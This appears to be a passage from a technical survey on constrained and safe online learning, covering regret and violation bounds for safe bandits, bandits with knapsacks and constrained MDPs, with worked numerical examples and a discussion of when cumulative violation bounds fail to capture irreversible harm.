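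$$V_t(\kappa) = \underbrace{\big(\text{expected extra loss of } a_t \text{ over } \tilde a_t\big)}_{\text{cost of safety}} - \;\kappa\,\underbrace{\big(\text{expected disagreement at } a_t\big)}_{\text{information gained}} ,$$

where the extra loss is the worst case over possible losses, and the disagreement is the widest gap between the values that the remaining functions give to $a_t$. $V_t$ is small if the learner learns something whenever safety costs it something. With probability at least $1-3\delta$, every action is safe and

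$$\text{Regret}_T \le \sum_{t=1}^T V_t(\kappa) + \kappa \inf_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha T + \frac{20\,R\,E(\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big\} + L + \sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}$$

for every $\kappa > 0$. Here $E(\alpha)$ is the eluder dimension. Roughly, it is the length of the longest list of actions in which each value could still surprise, by more than $\alpha$, someone who knows the values of all the earlier ones. For linear functions of $d$ coordinates it is of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$.

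In the heat example, the recommended speed is 0.568 and the safe speed is 0.446, a reduction of 0.122. The slopes that remain possible span a range of 0.24, so the predicted heat at speed 0.446 spans a range of 0.107. The ratio of the speed reduction to the heat range is 1.14, so any $\kappa$ above 1.14 makes $V_t$ negative in this round. For linear constraints, shrinking the recommended action keeps this ratio below a constant proportional to $1/b$ in every round, where $b$ is the radius of the ball of actions that the learner knows to be safe at the start. If the losses are also linear, regret is of order $(d/b)\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms, so halving $b$ doubles the bound.

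Learning can be impossible if the learner starts with only one point it knows is safe. Let the machine's constraint be $f x \le 0$, where $f$ is somewhere between $-1$ and 1. Every speed is allowed if $f$ is negative, but only speed 0 is allowed if $f$ is positive. The learner can safely stay at speed 0, but $f \cdot 0$ is 0 whatever $f$ is, so measurements there contain only noise. It therefore never has grounds to move, and its regret is $T$ if $f$ is negative. It can find out whether moving is safe only by risking a violation or by asking someone who knows.

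Sridharan and Yoo show that such traps are the general obstacle to sublinear regret. A trap is a set of safe actions, all worse than the best safe action by at least some $c > 0$, such that knowing the constraint exactly at every action in the set would not prove any action outside it safe. A learner that starts in a trap has regret of at least $cT$. They prove that if the average of $V_t(\kappa)$ stays above zero in the long run for every mapping, a trap exists and no safe learner has sublinear regret. The proof assumes a finite eluder dimension and a special fixed loss, under which no unsafe action beats the best safe one. The result is also asymptotic, so it determines whether sublinear regret is possible but not the best rate.

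If only the total violation matters, the learner no longer faces these traps. Sridharan and Yoo show that a learner that simply plays the recommended actions has low regret, and that the signed sum of its violations is sublinear whenever the eluder dimension is well behaved. In the example with $f$ equal to 1 or $-1$ and a measurement error of about 0.1, a single round at full speed would be enough to identify $f$, and it would violate the constraint by at most 1.

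For most classes of functions, their result proves that an algorithm exists but doesn't provide one that runs in reasonable time. Linear losses with linear constraints are an exception.

### Constraints that change slowly

If the constraint changes between rounds, a decision that is safe in one round may violate the constraint in the next. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, assume that no constraint value changes by more than a known $\delta$ from one round to the next (a distance, not a failure probability). They also assume that the first decision is safe and that in every round some decision satisfies the constraint by a fixed margin. As in most of the earlier sections, the learner sees the whole loss and constraint functions after each round, without noise.

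Their simplest method solves the previous round's problem with the constraint tightened by $\delta$:

$$x_t = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} f_{t-1}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_{t-1}(x) + \delta \le 0 .$$

The learner satisfies the constraint in every round because $g_t(x_t) \le g_{t-1}(x_t) + \delta \le 0$. Mahdavi and colleagues used a margin to make violations cancel out by the end, but the margin $\delta$ here prevents any violation.

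If a machine's speed limit changes by at most 0.01 per round, the method runs the machine 0.01 below the latest limit. Compared with the best allowed speed in each round, it loses 0.01 per round on average, or about 100 over 10,000 rounds.

That is also how Hamoud and colleagues measure regret in general: the comparator may change every round. For strongly convex losses the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{(V_f + V_g)\,T},$$

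where $V_f$ bounds the total change in the losses and $V_g = \delta T$ the total change in the constraints. With losses that never change, and ignoring constants, the bound over 10,000 rounds is 1,000 for $\delta = 0.01$ and 100 for $\delta = 0.0001$. It is sublinear only if $\delta$ shrinks as the horizon grows. The losses have to change slowly as well. If they alternate between two functions that differ by a constant, $V_f$ grows like $T$ and the regret bound becomes empty, although the decisions remain safe.

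Solving a constrained problem every round takes a lot of computation, so the main algorithm solves one only at the start. After that, it chooses $x_t$ by minimizing $f_{t-1} + \lambda_t g_{t-1}$ over the simple set $\mathcal{X}$. Unlike the usual primal-dual method, it uses two step sizes for the multiplier $\lambda_t$, because a single one generally cannot suit both decreases and increases. When the tightened constraint has slack, $\lambda_t$ may decrease only by a small step, because a large one would let the decision overshoot the tightened limit. When the tightened constraint is violated, $\lambda_t$ has to increase by a step large enough to restore it at once.

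This version keeps the same rate for strongly convex losses. For general convex losses, the bounds are weaker: order $(V_f+V_g)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for the simple method and $(V_f+V_g)^{1/7}T^{6/7}$ for the method with a penalty. If $V_f + V_g$ is 1, these bounds are about 460 and 2,700 over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

### Polyak feasibility steps

For a fixed constraint without noise, a learner can have no violations, regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ against arbitrary convex losses, and very little computation. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* achieves this with only the constraint's value and one subgradient at the decision played, which is the information that Mahdavi and colleagues used. The learner first takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss, to $y_t = x_t - \eta \nabla f_t(x_t)$. It then corrects the step:

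$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}}\left(y_t - \frac{\big[g(x_t) + s_t\cdot(y_t - x_t) + \rho\big]_+}{\|s_t\|^2}\, s_t\right),$$

where $s_t$ is the subgradient, $\rho$ a small margin and $\mathcal{B}$ a simple ball around the allowed set. The bracket estimates the tightened constraint's value at $y_t$ from the tangent at $x_t$. If the estimate is positive, the learner moves back just far enough to make it zero. Boris Polyak proposed this choice of step length in 1969 for ordinary minimization.

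The tangent lies below the true constraint function, so the corrected point can still violate the tightened constraint, and the margin must be at least as large as that violation. Each correction multiplies the distance to the tightened set by at most $\sqrt{1-\sigma^2/G^2}$, where $G$ bounds the constraint's slope from above and $\sigma$ bounds it from below near the boundary. Each gradient step adds at most $\eta$ times the slope of the loss. The distance therefore never exceeds a constant times $\eta$, and a margin $\rho$ of the same order keeps the decision inside the true set. With $\eta$ and $\rho$ both of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, the margin adds regret of order $\rho T = \sqrt{T}$, which is no larger in order than the regret of gradient descent itself.

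For the machine with limit 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, one valid choice is $\eta = \rho = 0.0025$. The speed starts at zero, climbs for 199 rounds to 0.4975, and stays there. It never exceeds the limit, and the regret is about 75, two thirds of which comes from the climb.

The theorem requires a first decision with slack of at least $\rho$. Without one, a slightly smaller $\eta$ still guarantees that all violations occur within the first $O(\log T)$ rounds, which with the machine's constants are the first 14 of 10,000. A safe start therefore prevents violations in at most 14 rounds, which matters little unless one of those violations would be serious.

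In a two-dimensional simulation, the method never broke the constraint, while the drift-plus-penalty algorithm of Yu, Neely and Wei had lower regret but did break it. *Data-Dependent Regret and Polyak Corrections for Constrained Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) tightens the method's regret bound by using the gradients the learner encounters instead of their maximum, and by accounting for how far the corrections move the decision. The new bound was 38 to 43% lower in Zhang's experiments. A variant with adaptive step sizes replaces $\sqrt{T}$ in the main term with the square root of the summed squared gradients and keeps every round feasible. The term for the margin remains in the bound, so small gradients reduce only part of it.

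### What can still go wrong

When measurements are noisy, "no violation" means no violation with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the whole run. If this guarantee fails, the violation can last for many rounds. In the heat example with a single test of 100 rounds, the confidence interval lies entirely below the true $a$ in about one of every 740 runs. If the estimate were 0.87, the interval would end at 0.99, and the learner would settle at a speed of 0.505. The violation in each round would be small, but it would add up to about 50 over the remaining 9,900 rounds. If 100 learners each have a 1% chance of failing, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 63%.

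Some guarantees of zero violation concern only an expected value. Hutchinson and colleagues extend their method to random constraints, where it ensures $\mathbb{E}[g_t(x_t)] \le 0$ in every round. For the machine with the random limit, this guarantee still allows a violation in about half the rounds. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that many zero-violation results with a safe fallback rely on the assumptions that no single violation exceeds a known bound and that the fallback has a known amount of slack. The learner can then explore aggressively with some known probability without losing the guarantee. If the worst violation could be arbitrarily large, no such probability would be small enough.

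Controlling the outcome itself requires a further margin. Suppose the heat itself, and not just the thermometer reading, fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even a learner that knows $a$ must then slow the machine to 0.2 to keep the average heat three standard deviations below the limit of 0.5, and the heat would still exceed the limit in about 13 of 10,000 rounds. *Safety by Design* (2026) addresses this stricter requirement for a model in which larger actions cause larger fluctuations. It doesn't need to assume a safe start separately because the zero action has no cost in its model, though this is also prior information.

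The methods of Hamoud and colleagues and the Polyak steps involve no failure probability, but their margins depend on constants that someone has to supply. If the constraint jumps by 0.1 when $\delta$ is 0.01, the violation can reach 0.09.

An error in the assumed form can do more damage than noise. Suppose heat grows as $2x^2$. The speed limit is still 0.5, and speeds up to 0.25 are still safe, so the test stays within the limit. But the machine produces only 0.125 units of heat at speed 0.25, so a learner that assumes a straight line estimates $a$ at about 0.5. After 100 test rounds, the upper end of its interval for $a$ is 0.62, and it declares speed 0.8 safe. The heat at that speed is about 1.3, more than twice the allowed amount. A longer test would only narrow the interval around the wrong slope and raise the declared speed limit toward 1.

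## What changes when a spent budget stops the learner?

A safe learner prevents violations by making cautious decisions. Under a hard budget, the learner has a fixed stock of some resource and must stop when the stock runs out, which prevents violations even if its decisions are not cautious. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) introduced the general model for this case, named after the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit into a bag of limited size.

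In each round the learner picks one of $m$ actions. It earns a reward between 0 and 1 and uses between 0 and 1 units of each of $d$ resources. It sees the reward and resource use only for the action it picked. The process ends after $T$ rounds, or as soon as the total use of some resource exceeds its budget. For example, a shop with limited stock chooses a price for each new customer. A sale at price $p$ earns $p$ and uses one item.

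Total use can exceed the budget by at most one unit, in the last round. Celli, Castiglioni and Kroer (2022), in *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks*, prevent even this by allowing only a void action, which earns and uses nothing, once less than one unit of any resource is left. A bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ on signed violation would let a learner overspend by about 100 units in 10,000 rounds and keep earning. A hard budget prevents this, but a learner that paces its spending badly loses reward.

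### When a mix beats every single action

Suppose the machine has 500 litres of fuel for 1,000 rounds. In each round it can run fast, which earns 1 and burns 1 litre, or slowly, which earns 0.4 and burns 0.2 litres.

| Behaviour | Rounds before stopping | Fuel burned | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Always slow | 1,000 | 200 | 400 |
| Fast in 375 rounds, slow in 625 | 1,000 | 500 | 625 |

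The fast machine runs out of fuel halfway through, and the slow one finishes with 300 litres unused. Mixing the two uses up both the fuel and the time. The advantage of mixing can be much larger. If each of $d$ actions uses up a different resource, taking turns earns $d$ times as much as any single action.

Badanidiyuru and colleagues therefore compare the learner with the best policy that knows the distribution of outcomes and can react to the remaining stock. This policy is hard to compute, so they replace its reward with the value of a linear program, which is never lower:

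$$\max_{\xi \ge 0}\; \sum_{a} \xi_a r_a \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \xi_a c_{a,i} \le B_i \ \text{ for every resource } i.$$

Here $\xi_a$ is the number of rounds assigned to action $a$, which need not be an integer. The action's expected reward is $r_a$, and its expected use of resource $i$ is $c_{a,i}$. Time is one of the resources, with a budget of $T$ rounds.

Every such program has a dual, which looks for resource prices $\eta_i$ instead:

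$$\min_{\eta \ge 0}\; \sum_i B_i \eta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \eta_i c_{a,i} \ge r_a \ \text{ for every action } a.$$

The prices minimize the total value of the stock while ensuring that no action earns more than the resources it uses are worth. For the machine, they are 0.75 per litre and 0.25 per round. A fast round then uses resources worth $0.75 + 0.25 = 1$ and a slow one uses resources worth $0.15 + 0.25 = 0.4$, each equal to the round's reward. The whole stock is worth $375 + 250 = 625$, which is also the reward of the best mix.

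### One learner picks actions, another sets prices

The learner doesn't know the rewards, the consumption or the right prices at the start. The PrimalDualBwK algorithm of Badanidiyuru and colleagues estimates all three as it goes. It first chooses the units so that every resource has the same budget $B$. After trying each action once, with all prices set to 1, it repeats three steps:

1. For each action, estimate the reward and the consumption optimistically, using the upper end of the confidence interval for the reward and the lower end for the consumption.
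2. Play the action with the highest ratio of estimated reward to estimated cost at the current prices.
3. Multiply the price of each resource by $(1+\epsilon)^{\ell_i}$, where $\ell_i$ is the estimated use of resource $i$ and $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln d / B}$.

The third step is itself an online learning algorithm called Hedge. Its options are the resources, and it gives more weight to those that the chosen actions use most. One learner therefore looks for the actions with the best value relative to their weighted resource use, while Hedge increases the weight on the scarcest resource.

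Suppose the machine's outcomes are not random, so one trial of each setting reveals them. In equal units, each round uses half a unit of time. At equal prices, a fast round has the better ratio, $1/1.5$ against $0.4/0.7$, so the machine runs fast and the price of fuel rises relative to that of time. After about 23 rounds, the price of fuel is 1.5 times that of time, and the two settings have equal ratios. From then on, the machine runs fast in three of every eight rounds, which is the best mix. It runs out of fuel about 23 rounds early and earns about 619 of the possible 625.

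For random outcomes, the regret against the optimal policy's expected reward, $\text{OPT}$, is at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{m\,\text{OPT}} + \text{OPT}\sqrt{\frac{m}{B}}\right),$$

where $B$ is the smallest budget and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better in general, apart from those factors.

A regret bound in terms of $T$ could be uninformative here. A shop with 100 items, each priced at 1 or less, can never earn more than 100, but a bound of $\sqrt{T}$ for a million customers is 1,000. The second term arises because trying out actions uses up stock as well as time. With ten actions and a budget of 1,000 units, this term is about a tenth of $\text{OPT}$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

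### Spend now or save for later?

These results assume that the distribution of outcomes never changes. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018) lets an adversary choose the outcomes and shows that sublinear regret is then impossible.

Their example applies to the machine with 500 litres and 1,000 rounds if the machine's only choices each round are to run, burning 1 litre, or to wait. Running earns 0.5 per round in the first half. In the second half it earns either 1 per round or nothing, and the learner can't tell in advance which.

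| Fuel burned in the first half | Reward if the second half pays nothing | Reward if it pays 1 per round |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 400 | 200 | 300 |
| 250 | 125 | 375 |
| 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Best fixed mix in hindsight | 250 | 375 |

A learner that burns $s$ litres early falls short of the best fixed mix by $250 - s/2$ in the first case and by $s/2 - 125$ in the second. Whatever $s$ is, one of these shortfalls is at least 62.5, and this lower bound grows in proportion to $T$. Seeing each round's reward before deciding would not help, because the learner still would not know the later rewards.

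The adversary in the 2009 impossibility result had to vary the constraint, but here running always burns one litre and only the rewards change. The problem is hard because the stopping rule makes the comparator stronger. If the second half gives no reward, the best fixed mix is to run in every round until the tank is empty at round 500. A comparator that had to spread its fuel over all 1,000 rounds would earn only 125 in that case, and a learner that ran in half of the rounds would match it in both cases.

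### How large a share of the best reward?

Since regret must be linear in the worst case, Immorlica and colleagues instead bound the competitive ratio, which is the comparator's reward divided by the learner's. In the example, burning 400 litres early gives a ratio of 1.25 in both cases, and no other choice gives a lower worst-case ratio.

With smaller budgets the ratio can be much worse. Divide the horizon into $T/B$ phases of $B$ rounds each. Let the reward for running rise from one phase to the next until, after some phase the learner can't predict, it drops to zero for good. Against the worst of these cases, every algorithm has a ratio of at least about

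$$\tfrac12 \ln\frac{T}{B} + 0.58,$$

apart from an error that shrinks as the budget grows. With 100 phases this is about 2.9. For budgets that grow more slowly than $T$ by some fixed power, the ratio is at least of order $\log T$.

Immorlica and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit. It is again a game between two learners, one choosing an action $a$ and the other a resource $i$, with the payoff

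$$r_t(a) + 1 - \frac{T_0}{B}\, c_{t,i}(a).$$

The first learner tries to make the payoff large and the second tries to make it small. For random outcomes, $T_0 = T$ works. For adversarial outcomes, the right $T_0$ depends on the comparator's total reward, which the learner can't know. It therefore guesses at random, on a scale where every doubling is equally likely. As *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* explains, the 2019 textbook on such problems, a guess close to the truth gives a constant ratio, so the logarithm comes from having to guess. Apart from lower-order terms, the expected reward is at least

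$$\frac{\text{OPT}}{\tfrac12 (d+1)\ln T},$$

where $\text{OPT}$ now belongs to the best fixed mix and $d$ leaves out time. With one resource and a million rounds, the learner is sure of only about a fourteenth of the comparator's reward.

Celli and colleagues remove the guess for budgets that grow in proportion to the horizon. Let $\rho = B/T$ be the budget per round. Their algorithm is also a game between an action learner and a price learner, but the prices may add up to at most $1/\rho$. This cap is just high enough to deter overspending. A learner that runs out $k$ rounds early has spent about $\rho k$ units more than a pace of $\rho$ per round allows. At a price of $1/\rho$, the penalty for this excess is about $k$, which is the most reward it could have collected in the missing rounds.

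The same algorithm, with the same settings, has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, when outcomes are random, and a competitive ratio of $1/\rho$ when they are adversarial. The share $\rho$ is what a learner would earn if, with probability $\rho$, it played the action that is best without a budget limit, and otherwise waited. An action uses at most one unit of budget, so this strategy uses at most $\rho$ units per round on average, and its reward is a share $\rho$ of the unconstrained reward.

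In the fuel example $\rho$ is 1/2, so the algorithm guarantees half the comparator's reward, while no algorithm can guarantee more than 80%. The guarantee is weak when resources are scarce. At $\rho = 0.01$ it is 1%, less than the 1/14 (about 7%) that the guessing algorithm gives over a million rounds.

### Following a spending plan

Web traffic rises and falls during the day in ways that platforms can partly predict, so advertisers rarely face either a fixed distribution or an all-powerful opponent. Meta and Google typically use such predictions to give advertisers a plan for spending their budget over time, along with a pacing algorithm designed to keep spending close to the plan. *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) shows that having a plan makes sublinear regret possible again, even if the distributions of rewards and consumption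 change arbitrarily.

The plan assigns an allowance $B_t$ to each round, and the allowances add up to $B$. The comparator has to stay within the allowance in every round, in expectation. The learner may deviate from the plan as long as it stays within the total. The algorithm is much like that of Celli and colleagues, with $B_t$ in place of the average $\rho$ and the smallest allowance, $\rho_{\min}$, in the price cap. Its regret is at most of order

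$$\frac{1}{\rho_{\min}}\sqrt{T},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The smallest allowance acts as the margin in Slater's condition, because waiting satisfies every round's limit with at least that much to spare.

In the fuel example, an even plan allows half a litre per round. The comparator runs in half of the rounds and earns 125 or 375, and a learner that does the same has zero regret. But if the second half yields no reward, 125 is only half of what early spending would have earned. The plan removes the impossibility by ruling out the comparator that gains from stopping early, so low regret implies a good total reward only if the plan itself is good.

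If a comparator exceeds the plan's allowances by $E$ units in total, the regret bound grows by $E/\rho_{\min}$, so small deviations loosen it only slightly. The early spender exceeds the even plan by 250 litres, which adds 500 to the bound and makes it useless against that comparator.

The comparator's strength also depends on what the learner sees. If the learner sees each round's rewards and consumption before choosing, as in some auctions, the comparator may use a different mix in every round. If the learner sees them only afterwards, the comparator is a single mix that must fit every allowance. In the machine example, a plan that allows 0.8 litres per round in the first half and 0.2 in the second would then limit the comparator to running the machine in a fifth of the rounds in both halves.

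Very uneven plans also weaken the bound, because $\rho_{\min}$ may be close to zero. When $\rho_{\min}$ is below $\rho/T^{1/4}$, Stradi and colleagues cap the prices as if the smallest allowance were $\rho/T^{1/4}$, and reduce every allowance by a fraction $T^{-1/4}$. The regret is then of order $T^{3/4}$ however uneven the plan is. If at most $\sqrt{T}$ rounds have such small allowances, the learner can wait in those rounds and use the original method in the others.

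The constants in the regret bound are large even when the plan spreads the budget equally across rounds. With $\rho_{\min} = 0.5$ and a bound that holds with 98% probability, one term is about 12,600 over 10,000 rounds, which exceeds the largest possible total reward. Over a million rounds, the term is about 146,000, or 15% of the maximum.

### Constraints that are mostly stable

Without a plan, a learner can still do well if the constraints usually stay the same. In their 2026 paper on constrained bandits, Stradi and colleagues measure how far the constraints depart from a fixed rule. For a single constraint, let $\bar g_t$ be the list of expected constraint values of all actions in round $t$. The corruption is

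$$C = \min_{g}\, \sum_{t=1}^T \|\bar g_t - g\|_1 ,$$

the total distance from the best-fitting fixed list. If an attacker changes one action's value by 1 in 100 rounds, $C$ is at most 100. The losses may change arbitrarily without adding to $C$.

No stopping rule applies here, so the learner can violate the constraint again. Total violation is clipped and computed from the learner's mixed strategy rather than the action it draws. The comparator only has to satisfy the constraint in total, as in the 2009 result, which makes it a demanding comparator. If the learner sees the constraint values of all actions after each round, both regret and violation are at most of order $\sqrt{T} + C$, up to logarithms, and the learner doesn't need to know $C$. Against a full adversary, $C$ can be of order $T$, and the bounds become trivial, as the 2009 result implies they must.

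In each round, the learner chooses only among strategies that satisfy an optimistic estimate of the constraint. Corrupted data can temporarily exclude the comparator from this set. To limit the damage, the learner uses an update that also does well against a comparator that switches strategy a few times.

This remedy fails when the learner sees the constraint value only for the action it drew, because it may never collect enough data on the best actions. The algorithm for this case first tries all actions equally often for about $T^\beta$ rounds, where the user picks $\beta$. Regret is then of order $T^\beta + C\,T^{1-\beta}$ and violation of order $T^{\max(1/2,\,\beta)} + C$. For 10,000 rounds and $C = 100$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are as follows.

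| The learner sees constraint values for | Exploration | Regret | Clipped violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| all actions | none | 200 | 200 |
| the drawn action | $\beta = 1/2$ | 10,100 | 200 |
| the drawn action | $\beta = 3/4$ | 2,000 | 1,100 |

With $\beta = 1/2$, corruption in 1% of the rounds is enough to make the regret bound useless. More exploration makes each estimate harder to distort, because a fixed amount of corruption matters less in a larger sample. But the learner breaks the constraint more often while it explores.

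### When does a stopping rule limit harm?

Under the model's assumptions, the learner can't exceed a hard budget, whatever it has learned. This looks attractive for safety if the resource is an amount of permitted harm. The model assumes that the learner sees the consumption right after each action, that no action uses more than one unit, and that waiting uses nothing.

Suppose a plant is allowed to release 10 litres of a chemical in total, and each action releases at most one litre. If a sensor reports every release immediately, the void-action rule keeps the total at or below 10 litres. If the reports arrive 50 rounds late, the plant could release 60 litres before the rule takes effect.

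A single action can also be harmful enough to exceed the whole budget. If the budget is 10 litres and one action can release 20, this can happen on the first action. Measuring in units of 20 litres restores the assumption that no action uses more than one unit, but the budget is then half a unit, so the rule does not allow the plant to start at all.

The regret bound for random outcomes includes the term $\text{OPT}\sqrt{m/B}$, where $m$ is the number of actions and $B$ is the budget measured in worst-case harms. This term is at least as large as $\text{OPT}$ unless $B$ exceeds $m$. With ten actions, reducing it to a tenth of $\text{OPT}$ requires a budget of 1,000 worst-case harms. A hard budget can therefore work well for small spills or minor faults, but a budget of one or two serious accidents gives the learner almost no chance to learn.

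Stopping must also be safe. A machine that makes parts can wait, but a pump that cools other equipment has to keep running. If the plant still leaks 0.1 litres per round while idle, stopping it at round 500 of 1,000 means it will leak another 50 litres. The rule would have to stop the plant while at least 50 litres of the budget were left. A ten-litre budget would be too small even if the plant never started, because it would leak 100 litres over the 1,000 rounds.

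## What do these bounds say when one violation is irreversible?

A hard budget at least fixes the amount of permitted harm. Under a sublinear bound, the permitted amount grows with the number of rounds, and only the average per round shrinks. Such a bound is a failure allowance. Anyone who treats it as a safety guarantee has to accept every pattern of violations that fits within the total, which is reasonable under four conditions:

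1. Violations add up, and any violation is as bad as another of the same size.
2. Each violation is small relative to the total that the bound tolerates.
3. The process continues afterwards as it would have without the violation.
4. The constraint function measures the harm.

A wireless transmitter with a limit of 1 watt on its average power meets all four. Two time slots at 2 watts use as much extra energy as one slot at 3 watts. Over a million slots, and ignoring constants, a total excess of order $\sqrt{T}$ raises the average power to 1.001 watts. A single slot at 3 watts accounts for only 2 of the 1,000 units in that total. The transmitter works after a burst as it did before, and its owner wants to limit power itself. (If a burst can burn out the amplifier, the conditions no longer hold.)

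Suppose the constraint function is the distance in metres by which a self-driving car leaves its lane. This distance does not measure harm, because an excursion of 0.3 metres is harmless on an empty road but can kill a cyclist on a busy one. A thousand harmless excursions also do not add up to a death. If a collision wrecks the car in round 50, the car stops driving, so its total violation stays at a few tenths of a metre, well within the bound.

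A leaked secret fails the conditions in a different way. Suppose a program that answers customers' questions must not reveal a password, and the constraint function counts the characters it reveals. Repeating a complete leak adds to the total violation but not to the harm. If the program reveals one character at a time, the early ones matter little, but the later ones let an attacker guess the rest. Once the attacker has the password, they can use it in every later round, whatever the program does. The program may also never learn of the leak, although the standard game assumes that it sees the constraint function after each decision.

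Papers in this field often use irreversible harm to argue for clipping. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that driving very cautiously after crashing a vehicle into a wall does not make up for the crash. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) mentions power grids, where repeated violations cause mechanical or thermal stress, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe violations may do irreversible harm. These examples rule out the signed sum, but the clipped sum suits only the power grid, where stress accumulates. For the patient, the size of the worst violation matters, and a single violation can be fatal even when the clipped total is small.

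Giving a crash a very large constraint value does not help either. Sinha and Vaze's bound for the exponential-potential algorithm is proportional to the largest slope $G$. If a crash counts as 1,000 instead of 1, the constraint function becomes 1,000 times as steep, so the bound becomes 1,000 times as large and still allows the same number of crashes.

### What the allowance is good for

This objection is to how people use the theorems, which correctly bound the total violation. Such a bound is useful where people can repair the harm. Suppose a warehouse robot sometimes knocks over a box, and a worker needs two minutes to pick it up. If the number of boxes knocked over in $T$ deliveries is of order $\sqrt{T}$, the share of deliveries that need a worker falls from about 1 in 100 after 10,000 deliveries to 1 in 1,000 after a million, and the warehouse can plan its staffing around that.

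Müller and colleagues also point out that some allowance is unavoidable unless the learner starts with further information, such as a known safe decision.

If the learner can practise in a simulator, violations during learning may do no harm, and only the final policy matters. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* bounds how many practice runs this takes for problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per run. To find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and with a violation of at most $\varepsilon$, the learner needs on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ runs, up to logarithmic factors. If the final policy must have no violation, the learner needs on the order of $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ runs, where $\zeta$ is the margin in Slater's condition. With five states, five actions, five steps, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\zeta = 0.5$, these formulas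 give about 310,000 and 31 million runs. The guarantee applies to the real task only to the extent that the simulator matches the real task.

### When decisions change what comes next

In the standard game, a decision does not affect which decisions are available or safe later. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, allows such effects. The learner is always in one of several states. Its action there earns a reward, incurs a cost and determines the probabilities of the next state. Play consists of episodes of $H$ steps, each beginning in the same starting state. Before each episode the learner picks a policy, a rule that gives the probability of every action in every state. An episode thus corresponds to a round, and $T$ is the number of episodes. If $R(\pi)$ and $C(\pi)$ are the expected total reward and cost of an episode under policy $\pi$, the learner's problem is

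$$\max_\pi\; R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit. The learner does not know the rewards, the costs or the transition probabilities in advance.

Suppose a delivery robot starts every episode at a loading dock. It can take a long corridor, which earns a reward of 0.6, or a ramp, which earns 1. Taking either route has no cost, but with probability 0.1 the robot slides off the ramp into an area where people work, and any action there has a cost of 1. Always taking the ramp therefore has an expected cost of 0.1. If the limit is 0.05, the best policy is to choose each route with probability 0.5, for an expected reward of 0.8. The best policy for a CMDP may therefore have to be random.

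In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) apply the signed and clipped sums to each policy's expected excess, $C(\pi_t) - \alpha$. They use the term "error cancellations" for the way negative excesses offset positive ones in the signed sum. If the robot alternates between the ramp and the corridor for 1,000 episodes, it exceeds the limit by 0.05 in every second episode, so its clipped sum is 25 although its signed sum is zero.

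Efroni and colleagues could bound the clipped sum only for algorithms that solve a linear program in every episode. These algorithms consider all models of the environment that fit the data so far and play the policy that is best under the most favourable one. Their regret and clipped violation are both of order $\sqrt{T}$. For primal-dual algorithms, which take much less computation, Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed sum. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes this to the oscillation of such methods, also seen in the machine under a price, which keeps individual policies from coming close to satisfying the constraint.

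The swings matter for AI training because, according to Müller and colleagues, most modern deep-learning methods for CMDPs are primal-dual. They reproduced the swings in a small random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps, in which high rewards tended to conflict with the constraint. The standard primal-dual method kept violating the constraint for as long as it ran. Changing the learning rate affected how fast the policy swung but not how far.

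### Removing the cancellation

Müller and colleagues damp the swings by adding two terms to the Lagrangian, one that rewards policies for staying random and one that penalizes large multipliers. The modified problem has a single solution, and the policies settle near it. Theirs was the first efficient primal-dual method with a sublinear clipped sum for an unknown CMDP, but its regret and violation bounds are both of order $T^{0.93}$.

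That rate is too slow to be much use. Ignoring constants, it allows 38% of a million episodes to exceed the limit by 1, compared with 0.1% for a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$. The method did better in simulation than in theory, but only after Müller and colleagues replaced the theoretical settings with tuned ones.

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reaches order $\sqrt{T}$ for both totals with a cruder Lagrange multiplier. After each episode, the learner computes an optimistic estimate of the policy's cost. If the estimate is within the limit, the multiplier for the next update is zero. Otherwise it is $(H+1)/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the largest margin by which any policy satisfies the constraints. This value is large enough that no policy can gain by violating the constraints. The multiplier doesn't depend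 on its earlier values, so it cannot build up and overshoot, but the learner has to know $\rho$.

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* removes the need for a margin when the constraints are random. In each episode, its algorithm chooses among the policies that satisfy an optimistic estimate of the constraints, without using a Lagrange multiplier. The linear-programming method of Efroni and colleagues also chooses policies this way and needs no margin, so the advance is mainly that rewards may now vary arbitrarily and that the same algorithm also handles adversarial constraints. To handle them, the algorithm tracks its total violation. It weights all past observations equally until the total passes a threshold, then gives recent ones more weight so that the estimate can follow a constraint that has changed.

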